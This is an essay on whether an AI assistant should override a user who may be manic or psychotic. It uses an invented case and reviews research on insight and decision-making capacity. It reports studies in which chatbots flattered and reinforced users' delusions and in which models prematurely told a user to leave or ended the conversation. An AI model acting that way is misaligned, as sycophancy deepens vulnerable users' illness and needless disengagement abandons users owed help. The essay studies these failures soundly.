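# Respecting a user's autonomy when the user may lack insight into their own condition

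## What is the dilemma, and what responses are open to the assistant?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers a user's messages, usually for as long as the user keeps sending them. Some users are psychotic or manic at the time. In a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs consistent with psychosis or mania, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) converts into roughly 490,000 people. Such a person may want to continue a conversation that worsens their illness, and may be unable to see that they are ill. The dilemma is whether the assistant should do as they ask.

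Psychiatry has long dealt with patients who refuse help because they do not believe they need it. Ethicists discuss the same problem as paternalism, or interfering with a person's choice for their own good. Now the patient may be talking to software that sees only text and cannot call his family to ask how he has been.

### A constructed case

Owen, an invented user, is 34 and schedules deliveries for a warehouse. For nine days he has been working with an assistant on a formula that he believes predicts earthquakes, and he has slept about two hours on each of the last three nights. Early on the assistant called his idea remarkable, and Owen now describes the two of them as partners. At four in the morning he asks the assistant to write an announcement for him to send to forty seismologists before breakfast, and a letter resigning from his job. The assistant mentions the lack of sleep and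 suggests a doctor. Owen replies, "I don't want to hear about doctors. I've never thought so clearly. Let's keep working." He has not mentioned a diagnosis or said anything about harming himself or anyone else.

The details of Owen's case are common in this subject. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) list sleep disruption and social isolation among the circumstances of documented cases, and note that some of the people had no psychiatric history. They add that the AI itself often becomes an object of the delusion, which may explain why Owen talks of a partner. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a manic test user who treats the assistant as a "hype-partner or co-conspirator" in ambitious plans.

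On one reading, Owen is an excited adult. People do stay up for nights on end over a program or a manuscript. He has heard the advice about doctors and turned it down. His formula is probably wrong, but adults are entitled to spend their nights on wrong formulas and to resign from their jobs. An assistant that overrules him treats him as a patient based only on messages he typed at four in the morning.

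On the other reading, Owen is several days into a manic episode. Mania is a period of abnormally raised or irritable mood and energy, often with little sleep, grand plans and poor judgment of risk, and his week fits that description rather well. In that case, the illness is causing both his wish to keep working and his wish to hear nothing about doctors. By the time the episode ends, he will have sent the emails and the job will be gone, and he may be appalled that the assistant went along with his wishes.

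### Why Owen cannot settle it himself

Owen will say that he is well if he is well, and he will say it just as sincerely if he is manic and lacks insight. Lacking insight means being partly or wholly unaware that he is ill, that an experience is a symptom, or that he needs help. The odds that Owen is ill after he says this equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of how likely an ill person is to say it to how likely a well person is to say it. When that ratio is close to one, his words barely change the odds.

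If a user's denial that they are ill is poor evidence of health, it is equally poor evidence of illness. An assistant that treated "I don't want to hear about doctors" as a symptom would leave a well person no way to show that they are well.

Owen's satisfaction with the conversation is no better as a test. *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (2025) points out that a patient may find replies entirely appropriate precisely because they reinforce a paranoid belief. Owen's medical history may not help either. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on hospital records in which AI-related psychosis was rare overall and most common among people in a first episode of psychosis. Many of them would have had no earlier diagnosis to mention.

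Owen could still give some useful information. The assistant could ask whether he feels tired after two hours' sleep or feels he no longer needs sleep, whether this has happened before, and whether anyone close to him has remarked on it. A well person and a manic one would tend to answer differently, even if neither could be relied on to judge whether they were ill. So there is a case for asking before doing anything stronger. The scoring guide in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) counts it as an error to treat an ambiguous or weak signal as confirmed risk without clarifying it.

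### False, ill, or unable to decide?

Whether respect for autonomy favours leaving Owen alone depends on facts about him that the principle cannot settle. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act accordingly. They divide it into authenticity (the values and motives really are one's own) and agency (the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices). Competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. Overruling Owen limits his agency whether or not he is manic. But if he is manic, the illness has probably already weakened his competence, and perhaps the authenticity of his wish as well.

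Three separate questions hide in "the facts about Owen", and people often answer one of them as though it settled the others.

The assistant can help Owen test his belief tonight by checking whether the formula predicts earthquakes he did not use to build it. If it fails, that would be little evidence about his health, since healthy people often hold false beliefs.

A delusion is narrower. It is a fixed belief that a person holds with strong conviction despite clear contrary evidence, and that the person's culture or community does not share. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) cites the wording of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis, which also requires that the belief be false and impair the person's functioning. The paper suggests that an ordinary biased belief may become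 a clinical matter as it grows less plausible and more resistant to correction. On that account, Owen's reaction to the test is important evidence. If the formula misses most of last year's earthquakes and he is disappointed and starts looking for his mistake, that counts against a delusion. There is more reason to worry if he concludes that the agencies have falsified their records.

Whether Owen is ill is also a separate question from whether his idea is sound, since people can have good ideas while manic and hopeless ones while well. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* partly reflects this distinction. It places psychosis and mania among serious mental health concerns and classes isolated delusions as a less severe signal.

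Even a firm diagnosis would not settle whether Owen can make the decision in front of him. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, and clinicians test for it by looking at how the person decides, not what they choose. Many people with a psychotic illness can decide about their own affairs. Owen also faces several decisions at once, and he may be able to decide to spend another hour on the formula but unable, tonight, to weigh up what resigning would mean.

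Research on assistants has mostly looked at whether they notice illness. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same thirty scripted messages from a simulated user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who drifts into psychotic ideas. Raters scored how far each model moved from naive engagement to a stable clinical view of the user, how confident it was, and what kinds of help it offered. None of these criteria measures whether the user could still make his own decisions, which matters most once an assistant considers refusing him something.

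### What the assistant can do

The assistant can do more than obey Owen or shut him out. The responses below run roughly from least to most interference. From here on, "override" means any response that, because of a judgment about the user's state, departs from the user's stated wish to continue. The mildest override is declining a request.

1. Continue, but stop affirming the belief. The assistant goes on testing the formula and no longer calls it remarkable. Owen loses a cheerleader, which he had no particular right to. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) asks for this much of any chatbot that meets signs of psychosis, together with a route to human support. It is harder than it sounds. One rater for Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, noted that GPT-5 "both redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence". There is also disagreement over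 whether it is enough. Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, check whether a reply to a user with psychosis keeps asking about the belief or encourages the user to continue, and they exempt talk about reaching professional help. The exemption makes sense only if continuing counts against a reply, so an assistant that calmly pursues Owen's formula with him would probably fail.

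2. Voice concern and continue. The assistant says once more that three nights of two hours' sleep are worrying, names someone he could talk to, and returns to the work. This takes from Owen the silence on the subject that he asked for, and he may well feel patronised. Practitioners seem to think the price worth paying, at least where the user has not objected. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, had two mental health support workers set the expected reply for nine scenarios, each in two versions, in which a user drops hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse while asking for everyday help. In all eighteen cases both workers wanted the assistant at least to suggest support. Owen is a harder case because he has already heard the suggestion and refused it.

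3. Decline one request. The assistant will not write the resignation letter tonight but keeps working on the formula. Owen loses a piece of help and keeps the power to resign, since he can write three lines himself. He can see the refusal and argue with it. This response also suits the way capacity varies from one decision to the next.

4. Redirect the topic. Here Owen loses control of what the conversation is about, and how much else he loses depends on whether the assistant is open about it. The support workers wanted an open version for the strongest psychosis cues, in which the assistant puts the user's safety ahead of the task. A quiet change of subject is worse in one respect, because Owen does not know that anyone has made a judgment about him. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, lists concealment of relevant facts among the ways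 an assistant could wrongly steer a user. The quiet version may not do much good either: the rubric in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) rates changing the subject without addressing the underlying concern as neutral, neither helping nor harming.

5. Pass the conversation to another model, or suggest a break. A transfer takes away the partner Owen chose, and possibly the thread of nine days' work. A suggested break takes little if he can ignore it, though repetition turns it into pressure. In the thirty-day script Claude Haiku 4.5 first told the user to step away from it on day 3 and did so on 28 days in all, which Sterna and colleagues call premature. The two GPT-5.1 models came to treat the user as ill and never once suggested that he leave. Those models are a year old now, but the contrast shows how far apart developers' choices can be. At first the raters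 could barely agree on which replies counted as telling the user to go, because some of them counted advice to seek treatment. The researchers had to separate "see a professional" from "stop talking to me", and an assistant can say either without the other.

6. End the conversation. Owen loses the work and the company at four in the morning, unless he opens a new window and starts again. The assistant gives up any chance to notice that he is getting worse. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in the same experiment, ending the exchange instead of answering the message for day 30. As Sterna and colleagues remark, Anthropic had introduced that ability for the welfare of the model and not of the user, so it is weak evidence that anyone thought ending the conversation good for a person in Owen's position.

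7. Alert another person. This takes Owen's privacy, and he cannot get it back afterwards. The conversation itself may go on, so an alert can accompany any of the other responses. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a careful form of it. An adult nominates someone in advance; if automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person, and trained staff review the case before a short message goes out without any of the transcript. The feature covers self-harm only. Had Owen nominated his sister, nothing he has written would reach her.

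The order is rough. Suggesting a break that Owen is free to ignore interferes less with his choices than changing the subject without his noticing, and a blunt remark about his sanity could hurt more than a polite refusal. The least interfering response is also not necessarily the best. On the scale that Peart and colleagues drew up with the support workers, a reply that helps with the task and ignores the distress ranks last, although it does not interfere at all. Peart and colleagues also cite an experiment in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and showed little agreement, because they differed over whether to put safety, engagement or cultural context first.

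## What does it mean to lack insight into one's own condition?

If the assistant overrides Owen, it does so because it suspects he cannot recognize his own condition. Doctors have made this judgment about patients for well over a century, and they still argue about what it means and how anyone could show it to be true.

### From paralysis to psychosis

The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word anosognosia in 1914 for patients who did not know that they were paralysed. *Is anosognosia a delusion, a negative symptom, or a cognitive deficit?* (2022) recounts that strokes in the right half of the brain had paralysed the left side of their bodies, and they insisted that nothing was wrong. *Insight and psychosis* (David, 1990) retells a later case in which an examiner held a patient's paralysed left hand between his own hands and asked whose hands these were. The patient calmly replied that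 all three belonged to the examiner.

Psychiatrists also met patients who denied being ill, but described them as lacking insight. In 1934 the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis provisionally defined insight as "a correct attitude to morbid change in oneself", and warned that nearly every word of the definition needed discussion. Psychiatrists influenced by psychoanalysis explained missing insight as denial, a defence against painful knowledge. The sociologist Gong (2017) traces how researchers in the 1990s reinterpreted this denial as a neurological impairment that the patient does not choose, and how campaigners then used the new explanation in law and policy. Many writers now treat "anosognosia" and "lack of insight" as synonyms, although only "anosognosia" implies that the condition itself causes the unawareness.

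### What clinicians measure

David argued that insight can be partial and has three overlapping dimensions: awareness of illness, the ability to relabel unusual experiences as symptoms, and acceptance of treatment. Owen would show the first by agreeing that he is unwell, the second by recognising his certainty about earthquakes as a symptom, and the third by seeing a doctor.

A person can have one of these without the others. David describes a 27-year-old man who sought out a psychiatrist because he believed electricity was building up in his brain, and he reasoned that psychiatrists know about brains and use shock therapy. He wanted treatment but had little insight in the other two senses. David also cites a 1979 study of 100 patients with chronic schizophrenia, in which 31 agreed that they had needed a hospital, a psychiatrist or a doctor, but only 14 of those 31 took their medication.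 Of the 69 who did not agree that they had needed any of these, 12 took theirs.

One of the most widely used measures of insight is the Scale to Assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder (SUMD), developed by the psychologist Xavier Amador and colleagues. According to *The relative contributions of insight and neurocognition to intrinsic motivation in schizophrenia*, a clinician using the full version interviews the patient and rates three general items. For each symptom, the clinician then rates whether the patient is aware of it and, if so, whether the patient attributes it to the disorder. For example, a patient might agree that he hears voices but blame the neighbours for them.

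In *Psychometric properties of the abbreviated version of the Scale to Assess Unawareness*, Michel, Baumstarck and colleagues (2013) tested a nine-item version of the scale on 531 patients with schizophrenia in Marseille. Each item scores 1 if the patient is aware, 2 if slightly aware and 3 if seriously unaware.

| Group | Item | The clinician rates whether the patient is aware of |
|---|---|---|
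| Illness and treatment | 1. Mental disorder | having a mental disorder at all |
| | 2. Consequences | what the disorder has done to their life |
| | 3. Effects of drugs | what the medication does for them |
| Positive symptoms (experiences the illness adds) | 4. Hallucinatory experiences | hearing or seeing things that are not there |
| | 5. Delusional ideas | holding beliefs that are delusions |
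| | 6. Disorganised thoughts | thinking that has lost its thread |
| Negative symptoms (things the illness takes away) | 7. Blunted affect | showing less emotion than before |
| | 8. Anhedonia | no longer taking pleasure in things |
| | 9. Lack of sociability | having withdrawn from other people |

Scores on the three groups correlate only moderately (0.39 to 0.50), so a patient who accepts the diagnosis may still fail to recognise a delusion as one. When a patient does not have a symptom, Amador's rule scores that item 0, which makes the patient look more insightful than someone who has the symptom and knows it. Michel and colleagues also tried treating the item as missing data and found the same three groups.

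Every item on the scale applies only after a clinician has found what the patient may be unaware of. All 531 patients already had a diagnosis when they were asked what they thought of it. An assistant therefore cannot use the scale to determine whether Owen is ill.

### How common is it?

Estimates of the share of people with schizophrenia who lack insight range from about 30% to 98%, and much of that range comes from differences in definition. The famous figure of 97% comes from the World Health Organization's International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia in the early 1970s. According to David, its raters recorded insight if a patient had some awareness of "emotional illness", and a lack of insight if the patient vigorously denied being disturbed. The patients had recently become ill. Hager (2026), in Psychiatric Times' *Anosognosia and the Criminalization of Schizophrenia*, adds that the figure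 covers 306 of the more than 1,200 patients, those on whom local clinicians and a standard classification agreed. They were presumably among the clearest cases.

Amador and colleagues' 1994 study used the SUMD. According to Neurotorium, an educational site, 57.4% of the patients with schizophrenia had a moderate to severe lack of awareness that they had a mental disorder, and 31.5% were severely unaware of its social consequences. PsychiatryOnline reports the first figure as nearly 60% who "did not believe they were ill", which is a stronger claim than moderate unawareness supports. Academic papers also give different ranges. Michel and colleagues give 30 to 50%, while *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia and their relationship with neurocognition* (Chen and Gao, 2026) gives 50 to 80%.

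Other widely quoted numbers come from the Treatment Advocacy Center, an American group that campaigns for wider use of involuntary treatment. In *Anosognosia*, its researchers Silver and Sinclair Hancq (2023) put the share of people who lack insight at about 60% for schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders and 50% for bipolar disorder, the illness in which mania usually occurs. The Center's current page lists ranges from published reviews of 50 to 98% for schizophrenia and 35 to 63% for bipolar I disorder, the form with full manic episodes. Both sets of figures count people who lack insight "to some extent", though a reader who has just learned about Babinski's patients will probably picture a more complete lack of insight. Silver and Sinclair Hancq estimate that about 30% of people with schizophrenia and 20% of people with bipolar disorder are severely unaware of their illness.

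Good figures for mania are scarce. The Center's bipolar range does not separate people who were manic when assessed from people who were well, although *Insight in bipolar disorder* (Látalová, 2012) concludes that insight is worse during an episode than in remission. *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder* (Chang and Huang, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the severity of mania and poor insight among 52 inpatients in Taiwan who had been admitted with mania. This correlation is somewhat inflated because the severity scale includes an item on insight. The patients had also spent three weeks in hospital on average, and their mean mania score had fallen to the milder range. The study does not report what percentage lacked insight, and the evidence does not support a precise percentage for people at the height of a manic episode.

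### Partial, and changing

Many patients have partial insight. In a review of ratings for 119 patients that David cites, more than half of the abnormal experiences fell into an intermediate category, in which the patient half-believed in them. David also describes a man who felt he had a power station inside him, with workers and cooling towers. He was sure of this even though he knew it was impossible. In *Insight into "Insight"*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab similarly observes that patients may recognise that a belief sounds delusional without believing that it is.

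Expressed doubt is therefore a poor guide to what someone will do next. People with firm delusions often do nothing about them, and David reports one psychiatrist's view that they act on their beliefs less often than people with strong but less fixed ideas. This was a clinical opinion, and David added that nobody yet knew how strength of conviction related to action. Still, Owen might say "I know how this sounds, and maybe I'm wrong", and send the forty emails five minutes later. An assistant that relaxed when he expressed doubt would be assuming, without good reason, that he wouldn't act on the belief.

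Insight also changes over time. Chang and Huang cite several studies in which it improved as manic symptoms subsided. Ryan (2023), writing about her own episodes of psychosis, says her self-awareness vanished as soon as symptoms took hold. But in a study David cites, 24 of 38 outpatients with schizophrenia could tell early on that a relapse was starting. Doctors stabilised 22 of these 24 without admitting them, whereas 7 of the 14 who could not tell went into hospital. So Owen may have been able to answer a question on the second day that he cannot answer on the ninth.

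Rose and Harvey (2024), in *Anosognosia in schizophrenia*, separate two things that the word "insight" runs together. Introspective accuracy is how well a person judges their own experiences, moods and abilities. Introspective bias is the direction in which the person errs when the judgment is wrong. In one study they review, people with schizophrenia and people with bipolar disorder took five cognitive tests and estimated how they had done. The two groups misjudged their performance by a similar amount, but those with schizophrenia thought they had done better than they had and those with bipolar disorder thought they had done worse. A rule of always discounting a user's confidence would correct one group and push the other further from the truth. (Owen, if he is manic, would more likely err upwards, but the bipolar participants had not been chosen for being manic.)

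A second experiment bears on how people respond to correction. Participants with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia sorted 64 cards by a rule they had to work out. After each card, they said whether they thought they were right and were then told whether they were. Both groups overrated their accuracy from card to card. The participants with bipolar disorder adjusted their confidence as the feedback came in, but those with schizophrenia did not. When the participants with schizophrenia judged their overall performance, they ignored the feedback and relied on their own earlier judgments, which they remembered very well.

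This suggests something an assistant could look for in a conversation. David found a gentle question useful: "How do you feel when people don't believe you?" He scored the answers from 0 ("they're lying") to 4 ("that's when I know I'm sick"), with being confused or wondering whether something is wrong in between. In a pilot study of 18 psychotic day patients, the scores correlated at 0.68 with three psychiatrists' joint rating of insight. The sample is tiny, and the patients were talking to a clinician who knew their history. But people can answer the question without first accepting a diagnosis, as Owen could.

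### Is it a neurological deficit?

Silver and Sinclair Hancq write that researchers think brain damage causes anosognosia in severe mental illness, as it does after a stroke. Hager, who sits on the board of a coalition that campaigns on severe mental illness, calls it a deficit "as concrete as" the denial of paralysis. The argument matters for Owen because a stroke patient's denial is plainly not a choice, and if a psychotic patient's denial is the same kind, that patient seems to have less autonomy to respect.

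After a stroke, doctors can see the brain damage. David found no such damage in psychosis and called it "highly speculative" to explain the denial by an undetected lesion. Researchers have since used brain scans to look for damage. Cooke, Fannon and colleagues (2008), in *Neurological basis of poor insight in psychosis*, scanned 52 patients and found that those who recognised their experiences as abnormal had more grey matter overall and in part of the right temporal lobe. The title of *The right occipital lobe and poor insight in first-episode psychosis* points to a different area, and Silver and Sinclair Hancq emphasise the frontal lobe. Chen and Gao report a meta-analysis that found the relevant areas spread across frontal, parietal, temporal and cerebellar networks, with no single one accounting for much of the difference between patients.

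The best imaging evidence for the neurological account is probably a study that Rose and Harvey describe, in which people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers judged their own performance during a brain scan. The patients showed less activity in two frontal regions that help people assess themselves. This is consistent with a fault in self-monitoring but does not establish one on its own, because a motivated refusal to think about oneself would also change brain activity.

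Patients who do badly on cognitive tests tend to have worse insight, but the link is weaker than we would expect if failing cognition were the main cause. Chen and Gao put the overall correlation at about 0.17, which accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in insight. The largest analysis they cite, covering 123 studies and nearly 15,000 people, found still smaller correlations for the standard cognitive domains. The severity of delusions and hallucinations was more strongly linked to insight, at 0.28, though this is also modest. Chen and Gao propose that poor insight comes from a failure of the capacity to work strange experiences into a coherent story about oneself. They have some evidence for this, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested the full chain from basic cognition through this capacity to insight.

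People without insight are often in good spirits, and greater insight tends to go with somewhat more depression. Denial, in the everyday sense, would explain this pattern, since unawareness may protect people. The pattern would also appear if learning that one has a serious mental illness were simply depressing, or if elation made people overlook their symptoms. To distinguish denial from anosognosia, Silver and Sinclair Hancq ask whether the person has noticed any change. Someone in denial has, but will not call it illness, whereas someone with anosognosia typically has not. This test works badly for mania. Owen says he has never thought so clearly, so he has noticed a change, and the test would classify him as in denial even if mania were causing everything he said.

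Stigma could also lower measured insight by making patients less willing to tell a clinician that they have a mental illness, since people who admit to one can lose their job or their liberty. Chen and Gao give stigma a different but compatible role. In their model, it affects how much awareness hurts without changing the awareness itself.

Reasonable disagreement may also explain some apparent lack of insight. The journalist Rob Wipond, whom Aftab quotes, points out that the most common reasons patients say they refuse psychiatric drugs are that the drugs do not help enough and have severe side effects. Those are good reasons, and a rater who counts refusal as lack of insight will misclassify the people who have them. But they explain less well why someone fails to recognise a delusion. In a 1964 study that David cites, researchers questioned 113 men with schizophrenia who were about to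 leave hospital. Only 23% said that their own delusions and hallucinations showed that they were or had been ill, but 46% would have regarded another person who reported hearing voices as mentally ill. Quite a few of these men accepted the idea of mental illness but did not apply it to themselves, which is hard to explain as a principled disagreement with psychiatry.

Lack of insight probably has different explanations in different patients, and perhaps in the same patient in different weeks. Calling it "brain damage" is an overstatement, and it encourages the belief, which Silver and Sinclair Hancq state outright, that nobody can convince these people their delusions are not real. David cites research in which contrary evidence influenced some patients, but he warns that chance events can equally strengthen a delusion and that confrontation can backfire. So testing Owen's formula with him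 is not hopeless in principle, though an assistant could do it badly.

### Only disagreeing with the doctor?

A more basic objection is that "lack of insight" does not describe a fact about the patient. The writer Rachel Aviv, in a passage that Aftab quotes, describes insight as the degree to which a patient agrees with the doctor's interpretation. If that is all insight is, the reasoning is circular. When a patient denies the doctor's claim that they are ill, the doctor records the denial as lack of insight, which is a symptom of the illness, and becomes more confident that the patient is ill. The patient could escape this only by agreeing. As early as 1823, the physician Francis Willis held that no one could count as sane "until he freely and voluntarily confess his delusions". Surguladze and David (1999), in *Insight and major mental illness*, call the traditional link between psychotic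 symptoms and lack of insight "rather circular".

Modern assessments of insight may still be influenced by whether patients are receiving or cooperating with treatment. *A proxy measure of clinical insight in psychosis* describes clinicians rating insight from patients' records. When the records contained no assessment of insight, the clinicians considered factors including whether the person was an inpatient or an outpatient. Being in hospital could therefore count towards a finding that someone did not understand their need for hospital care. Hager, who is not a critic of the concept of insight, cites a study of first-episode patients who received injected medication for two years. Clinicians rated the patients' insight as improving, but the patients' ratings of their own awareness did not significantly improve. Hager suggests that the clinicians may have mistaken cooperation for understanding.

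Judging that someone lacks insight can lead to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker named "epistemic injustice", a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers, such as giving someone's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. Psychiatric patients are especially vulnerable because doubting their word can pass for good clinical practice. Slade and Sweeney, in a 2020 article that Aftab quotes, argue that the label "lacking insight" can stop people from being credible about themselves and from exploring their own stories. They prefer the term "narrative insight", meaning a useful and meaningful account of one's experiences within one's culture. On their view, the harm goes beyond the occasional wrong diagnosis, because listeners may also discount a labelled person's true reports, including a report that the medication is making things worse.

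Aftab accepts much of this but still thinks lack of insight is real. He removes the diagnosis, the cause, and whether "illness" is the right word from the definition, since a sane patient and a competent doctor might disagree about them. He keeps awareness that something unusual has happened to one's mind, that it has affected one's life, and that one's experience is badly out of line with everyone else's. Someone who calls this a spiritual crisis can therefore have insight. A patient may also repeat the phrase "chemical imbalance" without having any. David describes one who alternately blamed her "ego boundaries" and a chemical imbalance, repeating explanations she had overheard. *Insight, psychopathology, explanatory models and outcome of schizophrenia in India* sets out a similar revision, which accepts local beliefs about illness and help from sources other than doctors.

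Under this narrower definition, outsiders can check a failure of insight without relying on one doctor's opinion. Aftab recalls a court hearing over forced medication where the judge asked a patient about his involvement with the CIA, and the answer made the delusion obvious to everyone in the room. He has also had delusional patients who denied having diabetes or HIV despite objective tests showing that they had it. In Rose and Harvey's card experiment, the scores showed who had misjudged their performance, without any need for a psychiatrist's interpretation. Patients sometimes supply the evidence themselves later. One of Aftab's patients believed that his family had abducted him at birth, but after treatment he said that they were his real family and had treated him like a stepson.

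I do not find any single piece of this evidence decisive, and neither would a sceptic, because the people in a courtroom can share a prejudice and a recovered patient may have learned what to say to go home. Together, though, the evidence makes it very hard to argue that every case is just a difference of opinion.

The reply is strongest for what Aftab calls frank cases of mania and psychosis, and Owen's is not yet one of those. The assistant would have to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on his accepting a label, such as how little he has slept, whether the formula fails, how he explains the failure, and whether he can say how the past nine days would look to his sister. Even this evidence is flawed, because Aftab's test is whether a person can see that he is out of step with other people, and the assistant, which Owen has consulted more than anyone else, told him his idea was remarkable.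 It ought to withdraw that praise and explain why before it treats his confidence as a sign that he lacks insight.

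## How do clinicians judge whether someone can make a decision?

Clinicians judging whether someone can make a decision ask about the decision as well as the illness, because a person who is manic and does not know it may still be able to make some decisions. *Dangerous Liaisons?*, an article on psychiatric evidence in the English courts, describes JB, a woman who did not believe she had schizophrenia. The judge accepted that she lacked insight into that illness but still found her able to decide about an amputation.

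### Four abilities and an interview

Appelbaum and Grisso (1988), in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, set out four abilities that make up the legal standards for competence, which is the American courts' usual word for capacity. Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi (1997), in *The MacCAT-T*, tested an interview built around them, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. The interviewer first reads the patient's notes and talks to the treating team, because the questions concern this patient's illness and the treatment on offer. Then the interviewer looks for each ability in turn:

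- Understanding is grasping the relevant information. The interviewer describes the disorder, the treatment, and its benefits and risks a piece at a time, and asks the patient to put each piece in their own words. If the patient gets something wrong, the interviewer explains it again and asks again.
- Appreciation is seeing that the information applies to oneself. The interviewer asks whether the patient has any reason to doubt the diagnosis, or to doubt that the treatment could help, and then asks why. A patient who disagrees can still score full marks if the reasons are not delusional.
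- Reasoning is comparing the options and their consequences. The interviewer asks what makes one option better than another and how each would affect the patient's daily life, and checks that the final choice follows from the answers.
- Expressing a choice is stating a preference clearly enough for others to act on it.

The tool has no pass mark, so a clinician still has to judge from the scores whether the person has capacity. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review, reports that the interview takes 20 to 25 minutes and has been criticized for testing mainly intellect and neglecting emotion's proper role in decisions. That may matter in mania, where a person can give coherent reasons for a plan that mostly reflects an elated mood.

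Patients who agree with their doctors need these abilities too. *Constructing Competence*, a law article, mentions a delusional man who wandered into a psychiatric hospital believing he was entering heaven. He had expressed a choice to go in, but he did not understand that it was a hospital.

### The test in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires an assessor to assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that they don't. The assessor must also take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding that they can't. A person doesn't lack capacity "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

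Under section 2 of the Act, a person lacks capacity if they are unable to make a decision because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, whether permanent or temporary. Assessors judge capacity for one matter at "the material time", and may not conclude that someone lacks it just because of a diagnosis or behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions. Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding.

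This list resembles the American one, but "appreciation" is missing. The psychiatrist Gareth Owen and his colleagues (2009), in *Mental capacity, diagnosis and insight in psychiatric in-patients*, treat "using" information as equivalent to appreciation. Beckett and Chaplin (2006), in *Capacity to consent to treatment in patients with acute mania*, read the Act differently. They had planned to test separately whether patients believed that the information applied to them, but dropped this because the Act did not list it. Yet one of their questions for testing understanding was "Do you believe that this situation relates to you?", so they seem to have tested appreciation anyway, as part of understanding.

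The Act's principles are useful for an AI assistant, even though Parliament didn't write them for chatbots and an assistant that declines to write Owen's letter isn't making a legal decision on his behalf. They place the burden of proof on whoever doubts Owen's capacity, and they don't allow that person to conclude he lacks it just because his formula is foolish or he sounds manic.

### How many patients lack capacity?

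Owen and colleagues used a clinical interview, the MacCAT-T and the Act's definition to assess 200 people soon after admission to three wards of the Maudsley Hospital in London. Of these, 115 lacked capacity to decide about their main treatment, either medication or the hospital stay itself. The share who lacked capacity varied widely with diagnosis.

| Main diagnosis | Patients assessed | Lacked capacity |
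|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder, manic episode | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Schizo-affective disorder | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Schizophrenia | 39 | 31 (79%) |
| Psychotic episode | 44 | 29 (66%) |
| Depression | 46 | 15 (33%) |
| Bipolar disorder, depressive episode | 6 | 1 (17%) |
| Personality disorder | 15 | 1 (7%) |

The true figures may be higher, since another 150 patients were never interviewed and they were more likely to be refusing treatment. King's College London's *New study into decision-making capacity in patients admitted to psychiatric hospitals* (2008) also reports that more than a third of the patients without capacity were being treated without being legally detained. Perhaps nobody had carefully checked whether these patients could consent to admission.

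Other studies give very different figures. Okai, Owen and colleagues (2007), in *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, reviewed 37 papers. In the 12 that classed inpatients as having or lacking capacity, the share lacking it ranged from 10% to 95%, with a median of 29%. The highest figure came from a study of voluntary patients that used an unusually demanding standard. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a later review in which 48% of people with schizophrenia had capacity. Using ordinary hospital records, Brown, Tulloch and colleagues (2013), in *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, found that 63.6% of the patients whom staff had assessed lacked capacity, but staff presumably assess patients whose capacity they already doubt.

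The figures for mania matter most for Owen, and they conflict. Beckett and Chaplin interviewed 50 inpatients with marked manic symptoms and found that 19 (38%) had capacity, compared with one in 23 in the later study. The two teams disagreed about whether a patient has to believe the information, which could explain part of the gap. Timing could also explain part of it, because Beckett and Chaplin returned to patients who had at first been too ill to consent to the research and interviewed them once they had improved.

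Beckett and Chaplin also report each ability separately. Of the 50 patients, 49 could communicate a choice, about two thirds could weigh up the information, a similar share could retain it, and only 22 could understand it, which here included believing it. The assistant can therefore infer almost nothing about Owen's capacity from his clear instruction at four in the morning.

All these patients were ill enough to be in hospital, and most of the decisions concerned treatment, so we can't apply the percentages to people who type excited messages at night, most of whom have no diagnosis. Incapacity also occurs outside psychiatry. Researchers in London have estimated that at least 40% of acutely ill patients on medical wards lack capacity.

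### Do assessors agree?

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. It equals the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In a Maudsley study that Okai and colleagues include in their review, two researchers separately interviewed the same 55 patients, up to a week apart, and reached the same verdict on 91% of them. Each judged a little under half of the patients to lack capacity, so chance would have produced about 51% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.82.

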